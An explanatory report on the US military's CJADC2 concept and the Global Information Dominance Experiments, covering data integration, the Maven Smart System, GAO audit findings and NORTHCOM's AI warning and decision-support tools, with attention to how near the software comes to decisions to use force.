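# CJADC2 and the Global Information Dominance Experiments: how far the Pentagon's decision-support software reaches toward decisions to use force

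## What CJADC2 and the GIDE experiments are

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US military's concept for connecting the data, software and staff procedures of all its services, and of allied forces, so that commanders can decide faster than an adversary. "Joint" means several services working together, "combined" means working with allies, and "all-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. CJADC2 draws on many separate programs rather than a single product. The Pentagon has built and tested much of the software in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a numbered series that began in 2020. The software informs, ranks or drafts choices for commanders and staff, but does not itself give the order to use force. How close it comes to that order varies from one step of the process to the next. Much of the record is classified, so part of any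 assessment relies on officials' statements.

### Who commands

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, defines command and control as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The definition appears in *Defense Command and Control*, its April 2025 audit of CJADC2. Command and control includes targeting, in which staffs select and rank targets and match a response to each. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a Congressional Research Service background paper for Congress, the analyst John Hoehn divided command and control into two questions, who commands forces and how they do it. CJADC2 is mostly about the "how", meaning the sensors, networks and software. Hoehn expected AI to blur the line between the two, since algorithms would make recommendations to commanders who may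 not understand how they were produced. That would make it harder to tell which part of a decision was the commander's own.

Orders to fight run from the President to the Secretary of Defense (Secretary of War since the department took the name Department of War in September 2025), and from the Secretary to a combatant commander. Each of the 11 combatant commands is led by a four-star officer. Seven cover a region, among them Northern Command (NORTHCOM) for North America, Central Command (CENTCOM) for the Middle East, and Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM). The other four have a worldwide function, such as transport or, for Strategic Command (STRATCOM), nuclear and strategic forces. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary, and the Joint Staff assists the Chairman. Neither commands forces, but the Joint Staff helps run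 GIDE, so the experiments involve people who advise on a war as well as those who direct it.

The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services sit outside that line. They recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. This division causes much of the trouble CJADC2 is supposed to fix, because the services buy most of the equipment and a combatant commander has to make it work together. In *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a paper for the Hudson Institute think tank, Seraphin points out that units from different services generally first combine when they arrive in the commander's theater.

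### The swivel chair

Analysts in a military operations center receive data from many systems on many displays. They turn from one display to the next, work out what matters and type it into yet another system. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis, and GAO found that the Pentagon still largely relied on it in 2025. Analysts retype the data because the systems use different classification levels and formats. A radar track of a ship might sit on one network and an intelligence report about the same ship on another, and the two would be combined only when somebody copied one across.

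The problem goes back to procurement, in which each service developed its own tactical network. Army networks could not exchange data with those of the Navy or the Air Force. This was tolerable while planning was slow. As Hoehn noted, joint doctrine had commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. Pentagon officials argued that in a future conflict leaders may have hours, minutes or potentially seconds to make decisions, particularly against an opponent with long-range missiles, jamming and cyber weapons. Much of the case for CJADC2 rests on that untested forecast.

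Copying data by hand also limits the use of software. GAO reported that, according to the Pentagon's modernization strategy, the services cannot use analytics or AI effectively to sort incoming data while the data remain in separate places. Tools that rank targets or propose plans therefore need the data to be joined first. That work was still under way in the autumn of 2026. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises suggested the Army and its foreign partners were "moving closer" to a single-screen data system, seven years after the Pentagon set out its goals.

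### From "every sensor to every shooter" to twelve functions

GAO dates the effort to 2019, when the Pentagon outlined its overall goals under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). Seraphin dates it to early 2018. In January 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense chartered a cross-functional team of members from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands to coordinate the work.

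The slogan of those years was to connect "every sensor to every shooter". Officials compared this to Uber, whose algorithm matches riders to drivers by factors such as distance and travel time. In the military version, AI would process data from many sensors, identify targets and recommend the best weapon for each, whether a missile or a cyber attack. The comparison explains the matching well but is a poor guide to the decision to use force, because an Uber rider has already requested a ride when the algorithm starts work, whereas someone still has to decide whether to attack a target.

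The Congressional Research Service recorded early doubts about whether any network could connect sensors to weapons securely and reliably under heavy jamming, and whether the Pentagon could afford one. Other analysts asked who would hold authority across domains, since commanders have traditionally delegated it within each domain. Some also questioned whether it was appropriate to reduce human involvement in military decisions. The Pentagon said it would keep humans involved throughout.

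The slogan is no longer official policy, though people still use it. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. That is one official's account, but it fits the cross-functional team's own briefings, which list "primarily sensor-to-shooter" among the things that CJADC2 is not. *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022), an official news story, still described JADC2 as a system that would connect any sensor to any shooter. As recently as June 2026, *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026), written for an Army engineering command, said the concept would connect all US military assets in a single network. A reader who sees the acronym in a press release or a budget line can therefore infer little about what somebody has built.

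In March 2022 the Pentagon published an eight-page summary of a strategy that Secretary Lloyd Austin had signed nearly a year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s JADC2 strategy* (2022) fairly criticizes it for offering little insight into how the Joint Chiefs and the services would make the idea work. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) does set out three functions that officials still use. To "sense" is to collect and integrate data from every domain. To "make sense" is to analyze the data and predict what an adversary will do, with help from AI. To "act" is to decide and pass the decision on, which the summary describes as combining the human side of decision-making with the technical means.

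Two short passages in the summary concern the use of force. The first predicts that AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" from the strategic level down to the front line. A superior would grant permissions in advance, and each would take effect when a specified event occurred. Part of the decision would therefore be made earlier, when someone wrote the conditions, and errors in the software that detects the event would matter more. The second passage, a single sentence under a heading about nuclear command and control, promises that JADC2 will "collaborate and integrate" with nuclear command and communications "where appropriate". The summary does not explain what would be appropriate, and the implementation plan behind it has classified content.

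The Pentagon added "combined" to the name in 2023, although the Army and the Air Force had already used the longer acronym in a 2020 agreement. Demarest (2023) reported in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* that Margie Palmieri, then the deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), told a conference that officials wanted to signal that US forces fight alongside allies "all the time". The change also committed engineers to sharing data with governments whose rules and networks they do not control.

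The most concrete statement of what CJADC2 should do is an initial capabilities document that the cross-functional team finished in October 2024. Pentagon planners use such documents to describe gaps and the abilities that would close them. This one groups 12 functions under four capability areas. The table below condenses GAO's summary, and its last column marks the functions nearest to a decision to use force.

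| Capability area | Functions | Nearest to force |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | 1. Process and display data from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. 2. Compare the people needed with the people available. 3. Track targets continuously. | |
| Planning, including targeting | 4. Fuse the joint force's actions for decision-makers. 5. Generate courses of action and select the best. 6. Align plans with higher headquarters and other commanders. | 5 |
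| Direction of forces | 7. Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement. 8. Send subordinates and partners orders that state the aim and leave them the method. 9. Monitor whether operations meet their objectives. | 7 |
| Operations with allies and partners | 10. Share data. 11. Include allied capabilities in courses of action and recommendations. 12. Inform and direct allied forces. | |

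A course of action is one candidate plan that a staff puts before a commander. Staffs have always generated several and recommended one, so function 5 could describe software that speeds up familiar work. The verb "select" is less clearly part of that work. As publicly worded, it could mean either that software sorts the candidates and a commander chooses, or that software puts forward one plan for approval.

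Function 7 is similarly loose. Rules of engagement are the orders governing when and how forces may use force. Software that manages them might only keep a current record of which unit holds which permission. It might also switch a permission on when a condition is met, much as the 2022 strategy's event-driven authorities would require, which would bring it much closer to a decision to fire. The 12 functions are requirements, so they are not evidence that a working system exists.

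Progress against the list is hard to measure. The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025, but GAO found no framework to guide the spending or track its results. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects fit into CJADC2. The Pentagon partly accepted GAO's recommendation to create a framework, saying that its process for managing related programs as one portfolio would serve that purpose as it matured. Seraphin criticizes the services for concentrating on linking networks and neglecting the harder work of developing courses of action together. The paper came out of work with a defense industry association, and its proposed remedy, many small projects around specific missions, would suit that industry. GAO, which has no such stake, also found each service and command pursuing its own projects largely in isolation.

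### The experiments

NORTHCOM started GIDE in 2020, and by the third round, according to Air University, it was working with all 11 combatant commands and with Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to intelligence data. The series then lapsed for some months until the CDAO, which the Deputy Secretary had created in 2022, took it over and relaunched it with the Joint Chiefs. *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023) announced the relaunch in January 2023. Defense News (2023) quoted the office's chief, Craig Martell, saying that his team wanted to learn "what's the right way to get after JADC2". A round takes place about every three months. In February 2024, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a first usable version of CJADC2, the "minimum viable capability", which *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’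 version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) described as an outgrowth of the series. Pentagon officials counted twelve rounds for GAO's audit, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported a thirteenth in April 2025, alongside a large Army exercise. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO has since added smaller events, called GIDE X, to fix integration faults that keep operators from using the tools fully. The rounds focus on sharing data among commands so that they see risk worldwide, finding and striking targets across the services, and working with allies. The word "experiment" is slightly misleading, because participants use live data on operational networks, and officials left some of the data equipment in the Pacific for real use after the thirteenth round.

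Software of this kind can do part of the work at five steps between a sensor's reading and an order to use force. It can join data from separate sources, warn of a possible crisis, build response options, draft plans to carry them out, and assign weapons to targets. The 12 functions cover these steps unevenly. Targeting appears only in the title of the planning area, and neither warning nor pairing weapons with targets is named in any function. Combatant commands have nonetheless pursued software for both tasks, NORTHCOM to anticipate destabilizing activity and INDOPACOM to plan and execute strikes across its theater.

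## Joining the data of separate commands and services

A headquarters can query only the data that reach it in usable form. A commander in the Pacific, for example, may want to know where a particular warship is and which US units could reach it. A drone may have filmed the ship, an intelligence agency may hold a report of its departure, and the US units record their fuel and ammunition elsewhere. To combine these in one answer, the software needs the records in a common format, permission to show them to that commander, and a way to tell which records concern the same ship.

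### From a report to a query

Some of the data arrives without manual entry. The main platform for joining it is now the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that Palantir built for the Pentagon. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data among its inputs. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions), and cites more than 150 sources, a figure from Palantir's demonstrations. Algorithms trained on labeled images identify vehicles and other objects in the video and imagery.

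Data on a unit's own status usually starts with a person entering it. Marine units used to file their situation reports manually, but Terrill reported in Military Times in October 2026 that they now use a Maven application. A higher headquarters can then search the report's data, which includes any mistakes the Marine made in filling it in.

The records then need a common format. Ron Fehlen, a vice president at Lockheed Martin, said in an article that The Watch (2026) carried from a Strategic Command publication that most US defense systems communicate in "about a dozen different software languages". Fehlen was promoting an "Interoperability Factory" for CJADC2, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but GAO's auditors also describe it. Translating directly between every pair of twelve languages would take 66 two-way translators, while translating each language to and from one shared format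 would take 12. In November 2022, the CJADC2 cross-functional team gave developers guidance on structuring data so that other systems can use them, but intelligence agencies still use different data standards from the Pentagon's. According to Breaking Defense's *How GIDE grows* (2024), Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, described much of his office's job as the unglamorous work of cleaning and cataloging incompatible databases.

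The owner of each record labels it unclassified, secret or top secret, and may also limit which countries can see it. Each level has its own networks. One technique for handling mixed permissions is "zero trust", in which the network checks every user and device at every request, even from inside the network. People with different permissions can then work in one environment and see only the records they are allowed to see. Two officers who type the same query may therefore get different answers, even when the software is working correctly.

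The next step is fusion, the merging of several reports into one track or record. For example, an intelligence report might place a destroyer at a certain point at 10:00, and a radar might pick up a ship six nautical miles away at 10:20. A ship making 18 knots would cover that distance in 20 minutes, so the reports may describe the same vessel, but they may also describe two. If the software or an analyst merges them, the radar track takes on the name, nationality and history in the intelligence report. The match is a judgment about probability, but it appears on a map as a single labeled symbol.

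The last step is to display the data. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported on a public demonstration of Maven in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He showed many feeds on a single screen, replacing the "eight or nine systems" that decision-makers used to consult. Users can switch types of data on and off. With a few clicks, they can turn an object on the map into a "detection" and move it into a workflow, where staff can develop ways to respond. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

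### Connecting data that stay with their owners

The Pentagon once had a more centralized design in mind. In 2023 the CDAO began to pursue a "data integration layer", a system to connect data sources across different computing environments. After a change of leadership, its officials redefined the layer as a computing environment that links existing data but leaves them in many separate systems. They told GAO that the department would have no single repository and no single integration layer "of any kind".

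Software engineers call this sort of arrangement a data mesh. Each organization keeps its own data and publishes them in a form that others can query. A central store would give engineers one place to check and correct records, but every service and agency would have to hand over its data, and an attacker would have a single target. With a mesh, the Air Force, for example, can go on running its own databases as long as it keeps the connections working. But data quality depends on each owner, and a query returns only what owners have chosen to publish. GAO thought it unclear how far the CDAO could build an environment that spans the whole department and connects to the intelligence agencies.

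In May 2024 the CDAO announced Open DAGIR (Open Data Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), a three-part scheme for buying software for the shared environment. The office would provide infrastructure that can take on new software quickly, the government would license applications to run on it, and a new acquisition process would move promising prototypes into wide use. The reasoning is that if the government controls the environment where data are combined, it can replace one company's application with another's without moving the data.

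Jamming would be routine in a war with China, and neither a mesh nor a purchasing scheme helps a unit that has lost its connection. The CDAO's answer is the Edge Data Mesh, government-owned software that moves data among front-line units when links are weak or broken. Its physical nodes sit near users or sensors and capture, process or store data, so a unit does not depend on one distant data center. The CDAO signed a production agreement for the system in the fall of 2024 and first showed it at a major exercise during the thirteenth GIDE round. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) described the results, drawing on an internal CDAO document. Part of the exercise took place in INDOPACOM's area with all of the command's service components, and officials left behind the nodes used there.

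CDAO officials listed the demonstration among their "wins", along with the connection of outside companies' software to the department's data infrastructure. They also wrote that it moved the Pentagon "closer to" a real-time, two-way flow between front-line units and senior decision-makers, which implies that the flow did not yet exist. Their account, as DefenseScoop reported it, did not include measurements of how much data got through or how much interference there was. It is good evidence that the nodes worked well enough for an operational command to keep them, but weak evidence of how they would perform against a capable jammer.

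### The Maven Smart System as the shared platform

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to reduce the time analysts spent watching drone footage. It is now the closest thing the Pentagon has to a shared display. In May 2024 the department gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. According to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), the contract would bring the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

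The war with Iran sped up Maven's spread. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol did not define a user, so these totals deserve some caution. Tom's Hardware put the number of active users at just over 20,000 in March, which may be an old figure or a narrower count. The Marine Corps was more precise, reporting that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. On October 1 it widened its license from selected units on the secret network to all its commands, on every network their members may use. The Army is adding Maven to its training and education (Stenson 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

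The users' work has broadened too. ExecutiveGov (2026), summarizing a Defense One report, quoted Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and was spreading from intelligence into logistics, readiness and budget data. Officials told Terrill's outlet that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. This growth requires computing power, which Mazol named as one of the department's biggest constraints. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center, so it has asked Congress to fund secure centers that the government would own and contractors would run.

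In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a program its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, to the CDAO, and gave the Army responsibility for the contracts. He promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the new status would push the services to organize training and maintenance, though she thought Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure". Vincent, reporting on the Marine expansion on October 20, three weeks after the deadline, did not say whether the transition was complete.

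The same memo tied Maven to CJADC2 as a whole. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that Feinberg asked for a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan", which would consider a single manager for the entire effort and a program office that could become Maven's permanent home. A former senior defense official, whom DefenseScoop did not name, distinguished a platform for sharing information, which finds possible targets and passes them to people for review, from a command-and-control platform, on which the military does the targeting itself. The official considered moving from the first to the second "a big deal" and thought program status could in theory open the way to it.

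### Where the joining fails

The most thorough outside check on this work is GAO's audit, which ran from December 2022 to April 2025 and included interviews at all 11 combatant commands. The auditors found that eight commands had their own data projects. The table summarizes their examples.

| Command | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command | Collaborative Partner Environment | Secure sharing with allies and partners |
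| Indo-Pacific Command | Joint Fires Network | Shared target picture for planning and carrying out strikes |
| European Command | Mission Partner Environment | Sharing with allies and partners |
| Northern Command | AI-based decision support system | Anticipating and monitoring destabilizing activity |
| Space Command | Joint Communications System | Combining data from certain space systems |
| Special Operations Command | Mission Command Systems/Common Operational Picture | Worldwide picture of special operations |
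| Transportation Command | Logistics data dashboard | Transport and supply information |
| Strategic Command | Global Data Integration | Data and communications services for other commands and the services |

Each project meets a real need, and a commander who has to fight with what is available cannot wait for a department-wide design. But the projects overlap. Central Command and European Command each built an environment for sharing with partners, so an ally that works with both may have to join two. INDOPACOM officials told the auditors they wanted guidance on which projects to put first, because there were so many approaches to the same problems.

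Although every command now has Maven, the services are still building their own data systems. Smith (2026), in *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*, reported that the Army plans to equip all 11 of its divisions, two or three a year, with a new command system that includes its own data layer. Anduril and Lockheed Martin supply the prototypes. The Air Force and Space Force have a separate "battle network", which draws on more than 50 programs of record, according to DVIDS's *Williams selected to lead DAF PAE C3BM* (2026). These systems may all eventually connect to Maven, but somebody will have to build and maintain each connection.

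Classification causes some of the longest delays, according to officials from the commands and the services. There are sound reasons for secrecy, since much command-and-control data shows where forces are in real time or would reveal how an agency obtained it. But GAO objects that the labels are often too strict and hard to change afterwards, even when officials agree that sharing would serve US interests. A service's authority to classify its data does not let it move that data between classification levels. An anonymous source told Vincent that Marines would gain "unfettered" access to Maven at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels, but an officer with accounts on three networks may still have to copy a fact from one to another.

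A further label, NOFORN, bars release to any foreign national, including allies. GAO heard of a secret database that carries this label even though it is critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia. Missing agreements between allies also limit sharing. Combatant command officials said that even if the United States has sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, those two cannot join the same network unless they have one with each other. A coalition of six countries contains 15 pairs, and the United States is in only five of them. Unless one agreement covers several governments at once, the other ten pairs need agreements that Washington cannot make for them.

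The best public example of such a failure, and of its repair, comes from GIDE itself. During the sixth round, in June and July 2023, Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series for the CDAO, and his team looked at the British participants' screens. He later recalled the moment to an industry audience as "Oh, you can't see that data?" Although Britain is one of America's closest allies, the repair took two more rounds. By the eighth, he said, the two countries could share data successfully, and the CDAO then set out to include the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Breaking Defense did not report which data were missing or whether the repair involved labels, networks or software. The episode still shows why the experiments use real headquarters and live data. A British officer looking at an incomplete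 map had no obvious sign that anything was missing, and the Americans found out only by looking at the British screens.

Contractors' proprietary designs are another obstacle. Programs request data from one another through application programming interfaces (APIs). When a company owns an interface's design, the government may be unable to update the interface or connect other software to it. CDAO officials told GAO that they had worked successfully with CJADC2 vendors on this problem. GAO reported the claim without endorsing it, and noted that full control of a contested battlespace would require linking hundreds of critical systems.

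### Dependence on one vendor

A shared platform removes many interfaces at once, which is much of Maven's appeal, but it also makes the department more dependent on one supplier. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared "vendor lock", in which the Pentagon could not change suppliers without heavy cost or rework, because the CDAO was relying on one contractor's AI software suite in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor, but it is probably Palantir, which said in 2024 that Maven powers the CDAO's CJADC2 initiatives.

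The Marine Corps describes Maven as a "government-owned, contractor-operated" platform, with data and interfaces that belong to the department. If that holds in practice, the Pentagon could take its data elsewhere and let other companies connect. But the Marines get their accounts through a license, and Stanley has called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", so the government seems not to own the core software. Staff habits, training and workflows would also be hard to move. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop expected that making Maven the "platform of platforms" would lock the military in for a decade, but still favored a single manager for CJADC2 for accountability.

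*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, notes that Maven uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had recently labeled a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the model's safety guardrails. A dispute between the Pentagon and one of Palantir's suppliers can therefore complicate a system that every combatant command relies on.

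Outsiders have little way to judge how well the Pentagon manages these risks. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 commands whether the change of program status might disrupt their use of Maven, Northern Command and Transportation Command said they foresaw no problems. Most of the rest declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon, which cited operational security.

### What the auditors asked for

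GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of Defense in April 2025:

- Establish a framework that guides spending on command and control and tracks progress toward the goals of CJADC2.
- Collect the lessons of experiments and real operations, and share them across the department.
- Identify, assess and address the main obstacles, such as classification.

The Pentagon fully accepted GAO's second and third recommendations. On the first, GAO replied that the portfolio process the Pentagon had offered could largely meet the need if it came to include clear guidance and an accurate way to track progress. GAO made the second recommendation because successes had stayed local. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own series of experiments, called Scarlet Dragon, and reported 62 software updates in ten months of one deployment. Its officers told GAO that other units would struggle to copy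 the method because nobody had written formal guidelines for it.

The third recommendation may be the hardest to carry out. The leaders of CJADC2 told the auditors that several of the obstacles lay outside their authority, and officials knew of no body working on over-classification. In late July 2026, more than 15 months after the audit, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open and had confirmed no action on them. Feinberg's acceleration plan could answer part of the first, since he asked for "clear accountability for results", but a plan to consider a manager is not yet a measure of progress.

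### How a bad record spreads

Every later tool starts from the joined data. An empty patch of sea on the map can mean that no ship is there, or that a ship was seen but nobody shared the sighting. Software that searches for signs of a crisis would find nothing in either case.

A wrong record does more damage than a missing one, because later steps build on it. Suppose the radar track in the earlier example belonged to a freighter and the software merged it with the report on the destroyer. A warning tool would show a warship where there is none. Planners would assign forces to deal with it, and software that pairs weapons with targets could propose a missile. By then the record would include a course, a priority and a weapon, and an officer asked to approve the strike would have to go back several steps to find the doubtful match. Joining data can also make evidence look stronger than it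 is. If two agencies pass on the same report in different words, the platform may present the two versions as independent sources that agree.

Analysts who copy data by hand make mistakes and leave things out, and a single display lets many people notice when two sources conflict. But an analyst who retypes a report also has to read it, and automation removes that reading along with the typing. Which effect is larger depends on error rates. In the remarks that Harper and DefenseScoop recorded, Stanley and Mazol talked about users and speed but gave no error rates.

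GAO found one clear gain from joining data better. The CDAO connected two large data systems so that planners could immediately see supply problems in a proposed course of action and adjust it. Central Command's planners had previously collected logistics data separately and combined everything in documents and slides. Some commands have adopted the new method, but it depends on supply data that the Pentagon admits are incomplete. Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture or connecting its supply chains back to procurement, and that the war with Iran had exposed the need for a better view of its munitions inventory. A planner using an outdated inventory could build a campaign around missiles that another command has already fired.

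## Warning of a crisis: the NORTHCOM experiments of 2020 and 2021

A planner who searches joined data has to know what to look for, whereas warning software checks the same places every day and alerts a person when something there departs from the usual pattern. NORTHCOM built the first GIDE rounds around such software because its commander, Air Force General Glen VanHerck, wanted to learn of an attack on North America while the enemy was still preparing it. VanHerck also headed NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. He told the Defense Writers Group (2022), a forum where reporters question officials, that defending everything in the two countries would be unrealistic and unaffordable. Early warning would therefore have to make up for some of what interceptors could not defend.

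### From a parking lot to an alert

VanHerck's usual example was a parking lot. Software counts the vehicles outside an adversary's command post in successive satellite images and, after some weeks, calculates the average and normal range. Suppose the lot typically holds 40 vehicles on a weekday, and the count rarely varies by more than ten. If 62 turn up one morning, the count exceeds a limit staff set beforehand, and the software issues an alert. Staff can then point another sensor at the site for a closer look, as VanHerck explained in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), the transcript of a Pentagon news conference. By April 2022 he was describing software that could itself redirect the sensor.

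The same method works for aircraft on a ramp, weapons leaving a storage site or a submarine preparing to sail. Colonel Strohmeyer, who also planned the first three rounds, gave Air Force Magazine the example of an adversary's bomber base where the number of vehicles had changed within 24 hours. A person would look at the alert, combine it with other intelligence and judge whether the adversary might be preparing a hostile act. The aim was to track a cruise missile's whole history, including when crews loaded it and what the aircraft had been doing before, as well as to detect it in flight.

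Analysts have long counted equipment to produce warning. Davitch recounts in a research paper on the Joint Chiefs' website that American analysts spent much of the Cold War "bean counting" Soviet aircraft and ships, and that the Soviet Union's rigid organization made mobilization fairly easy to spot. Software lets a headquarters count at far more places and far more often, but it does not explain why a count changed. A full parking lot may mean an attack, an exercise or an inspection. *Warning for the Gray Zone*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that machine learning on such data cannot produce the necessary insight without an analyst who knows the context.

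### Four experiments

The first GIDE, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise with four other combatant commands. The organizers fed an algorithm old satellite images and electronic intercepts of "enemy" force movements. According to Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2* (2021), the algorithm produced possible enemy courses of action and recommended American responses. The series therefore went beyond warning from the start. Strohmeyer thought the larger gain was that every command saw the same alerts at once. He said the commands had previously not collaborated until they were in front of the Chairman or the Secretary.

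GIDE 2 took place on March 22 and 23, 2021, with leaders from all 11 combatant commands and a worldwide scenario against two "near-peer" competitors. U.S. Northern Command (2021) named the three decision aids it tested as Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, but did not explain which did what. Shortly before, Strohmeyer had given Breaking Defense a more useful description of three tools by function, but he called one of them Pathfinder, so the two sets of names do not fully match.

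| Tool | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain awareness (Pathfinder) | Raw feeds from military and civil aviation radars across North America, Hawaii and Guam | A combined air picture and ranked options for intercepting a threat |
| Information dominance | Military, intelligence and commercial satellite images, plus intercepted signals | A view of daily activity at an adversary's airfields, command posts and ports |
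| Cross-command collaboration | The output of the other two | A shared 3D map with pop-up alerts when a pattern changed |

Pathfinder came closest to a decision to use force. NORTHCOM paired the round with a live flying exercise, Amalgam Dart, in which bombers played the threat. Strohmeyer said beforehand that the system would recommend which fighters or other assets to launch, and show how long each option would take and which had a high probability of intercept. A person would choose among the options. The round also drew on live Air Force readiness data, so planners could see which aircraft were available without phoning.

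VanHerck said that operators had used only about 2% of the data from the old radar chain across Alaska and Canada, and that Pathfinder used all of it. The one concrete result for Pathfinder came when his staff reexamined the day in 2015 when a gyrocopter landed on the lawn of the US Capitol. No single radar had produced a track, but the combined data from military, commercial and civil aviation sources showed the whole flight. This is good evidence that the old system discarded useful information, but much weaker evidence that Pathfinder would give warning, because the staff knew what they were looking for and when it had flown. VanHerck did not mention how many birds, clouds or harmless aircraft the same settings would have turned into tracks.

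GIDE 3 ran from July 8 to 15, 2021, again with all 11 commands and with a few allies as observers. An official release carried by Air University lists three stages. In the first, which tested earlier warning, the team gathered early signs from 120 days of geopolitical events and used real alerts to draw attention to adversaries' actions.

The second stage dealt with contested logistics, or moving troops and supplies while an enemy interferes. In the scenario, a peer competitor threatened a route such as the Panama Canal. VanHerck told Breaking Defense that commanders could quickly discuss the loss of the canal, work out ways around it and assess the risk. He imagined intelligence staff agreeing on an assessment and handing it to operations staff, who would create options. Logistics staff would then check whether the fuel, weapons and aircraft were in the right places. According to CSIS's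 *From Data to Insight*, which Strohmeyer co-wrote, VanHerck said that GIDE 3 had done exactly this. Here the software helped people adjust a plan after a disruption rather than predict one.

In the third stage the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, demonstrated a tool called Matchmaker. According to the release, it provided "machine-enabled crisis deterrence and conflict defense options", tied to real forces and to live aircraft or other units representing the threat. Blue and red teams faced each other at a training center in Alpena, Michigan, and shared data with an Air Force base in Florida. Strohmeyer said that machines offered "real-time options" where staff had once used slides and spreadsheets, and that humans made the final decisions. Officials did not explain in the release or in these interviews how Matchmaker ranked options, or whether it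 could recommend doing nothing. The second omission matters more for a deterrence tool, because a list that contains only actions presupposes that some action is needed.

The first three rounds relied mainly on historical data. Colonel David Morgan, who ran experiments for NORTHCOM, told Air Force Magazine that the fourth would apply the tools in real time. NORTHCOM had completed it by April 25, 2022, when VanHerck told the Defense Writers Group that GIDE had shown what machines could do if commands shared their data, but gave no figures. He also said he still lacked the AI he needed to give American and Canadian leaders more time to decide. Nine months earlier he had told reporters that the military could field the tools "tomorrow". Both statements can be true if the obstacle was buying and installing the software, and VanHerck did blame slow acquisition. He hoped the department would take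 over the work, which it did when it relaunched the experiments in 2023.

### What the "days" refer to

At the July 2021 briefing, VanHerck said the tools let the military act ahead of events: "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) took this to mean the Pentagon could someday predict the future with some reliability. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* reported that AI had cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances.

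VanHerck's own words support a narrower claim. He said that an analyst might previously have studied a satellite image for days before sharing it, or never looked at it, whereas in the experiments software examined it within minutes. He stressed that the experiments collected no new information. Much of the promised warning may therefore come from examining and sharing images sooner. If a satellite photographs crews loading bombers on Monday and nobody would otherwise look until Thursday, software that flags the image on Monday adds three days of warning. It adds none if the crews load the bombers under cover, or if an analyst would have opened the image on Monday anyway.

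A decision cycle also includes consulting other commands, weighing options and asking permission, and VanHerck gave no times for those steps. For some threats the old process already took only minutes. When a radar detected a Russian bomber, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, controllers phoned a command center, which phoned one of three regional headquarters, which phoned VanHerck's staff. He reasonably considered that too slow for an approaching bomber, but any improvement in such cases could not have been from "days to minutes."

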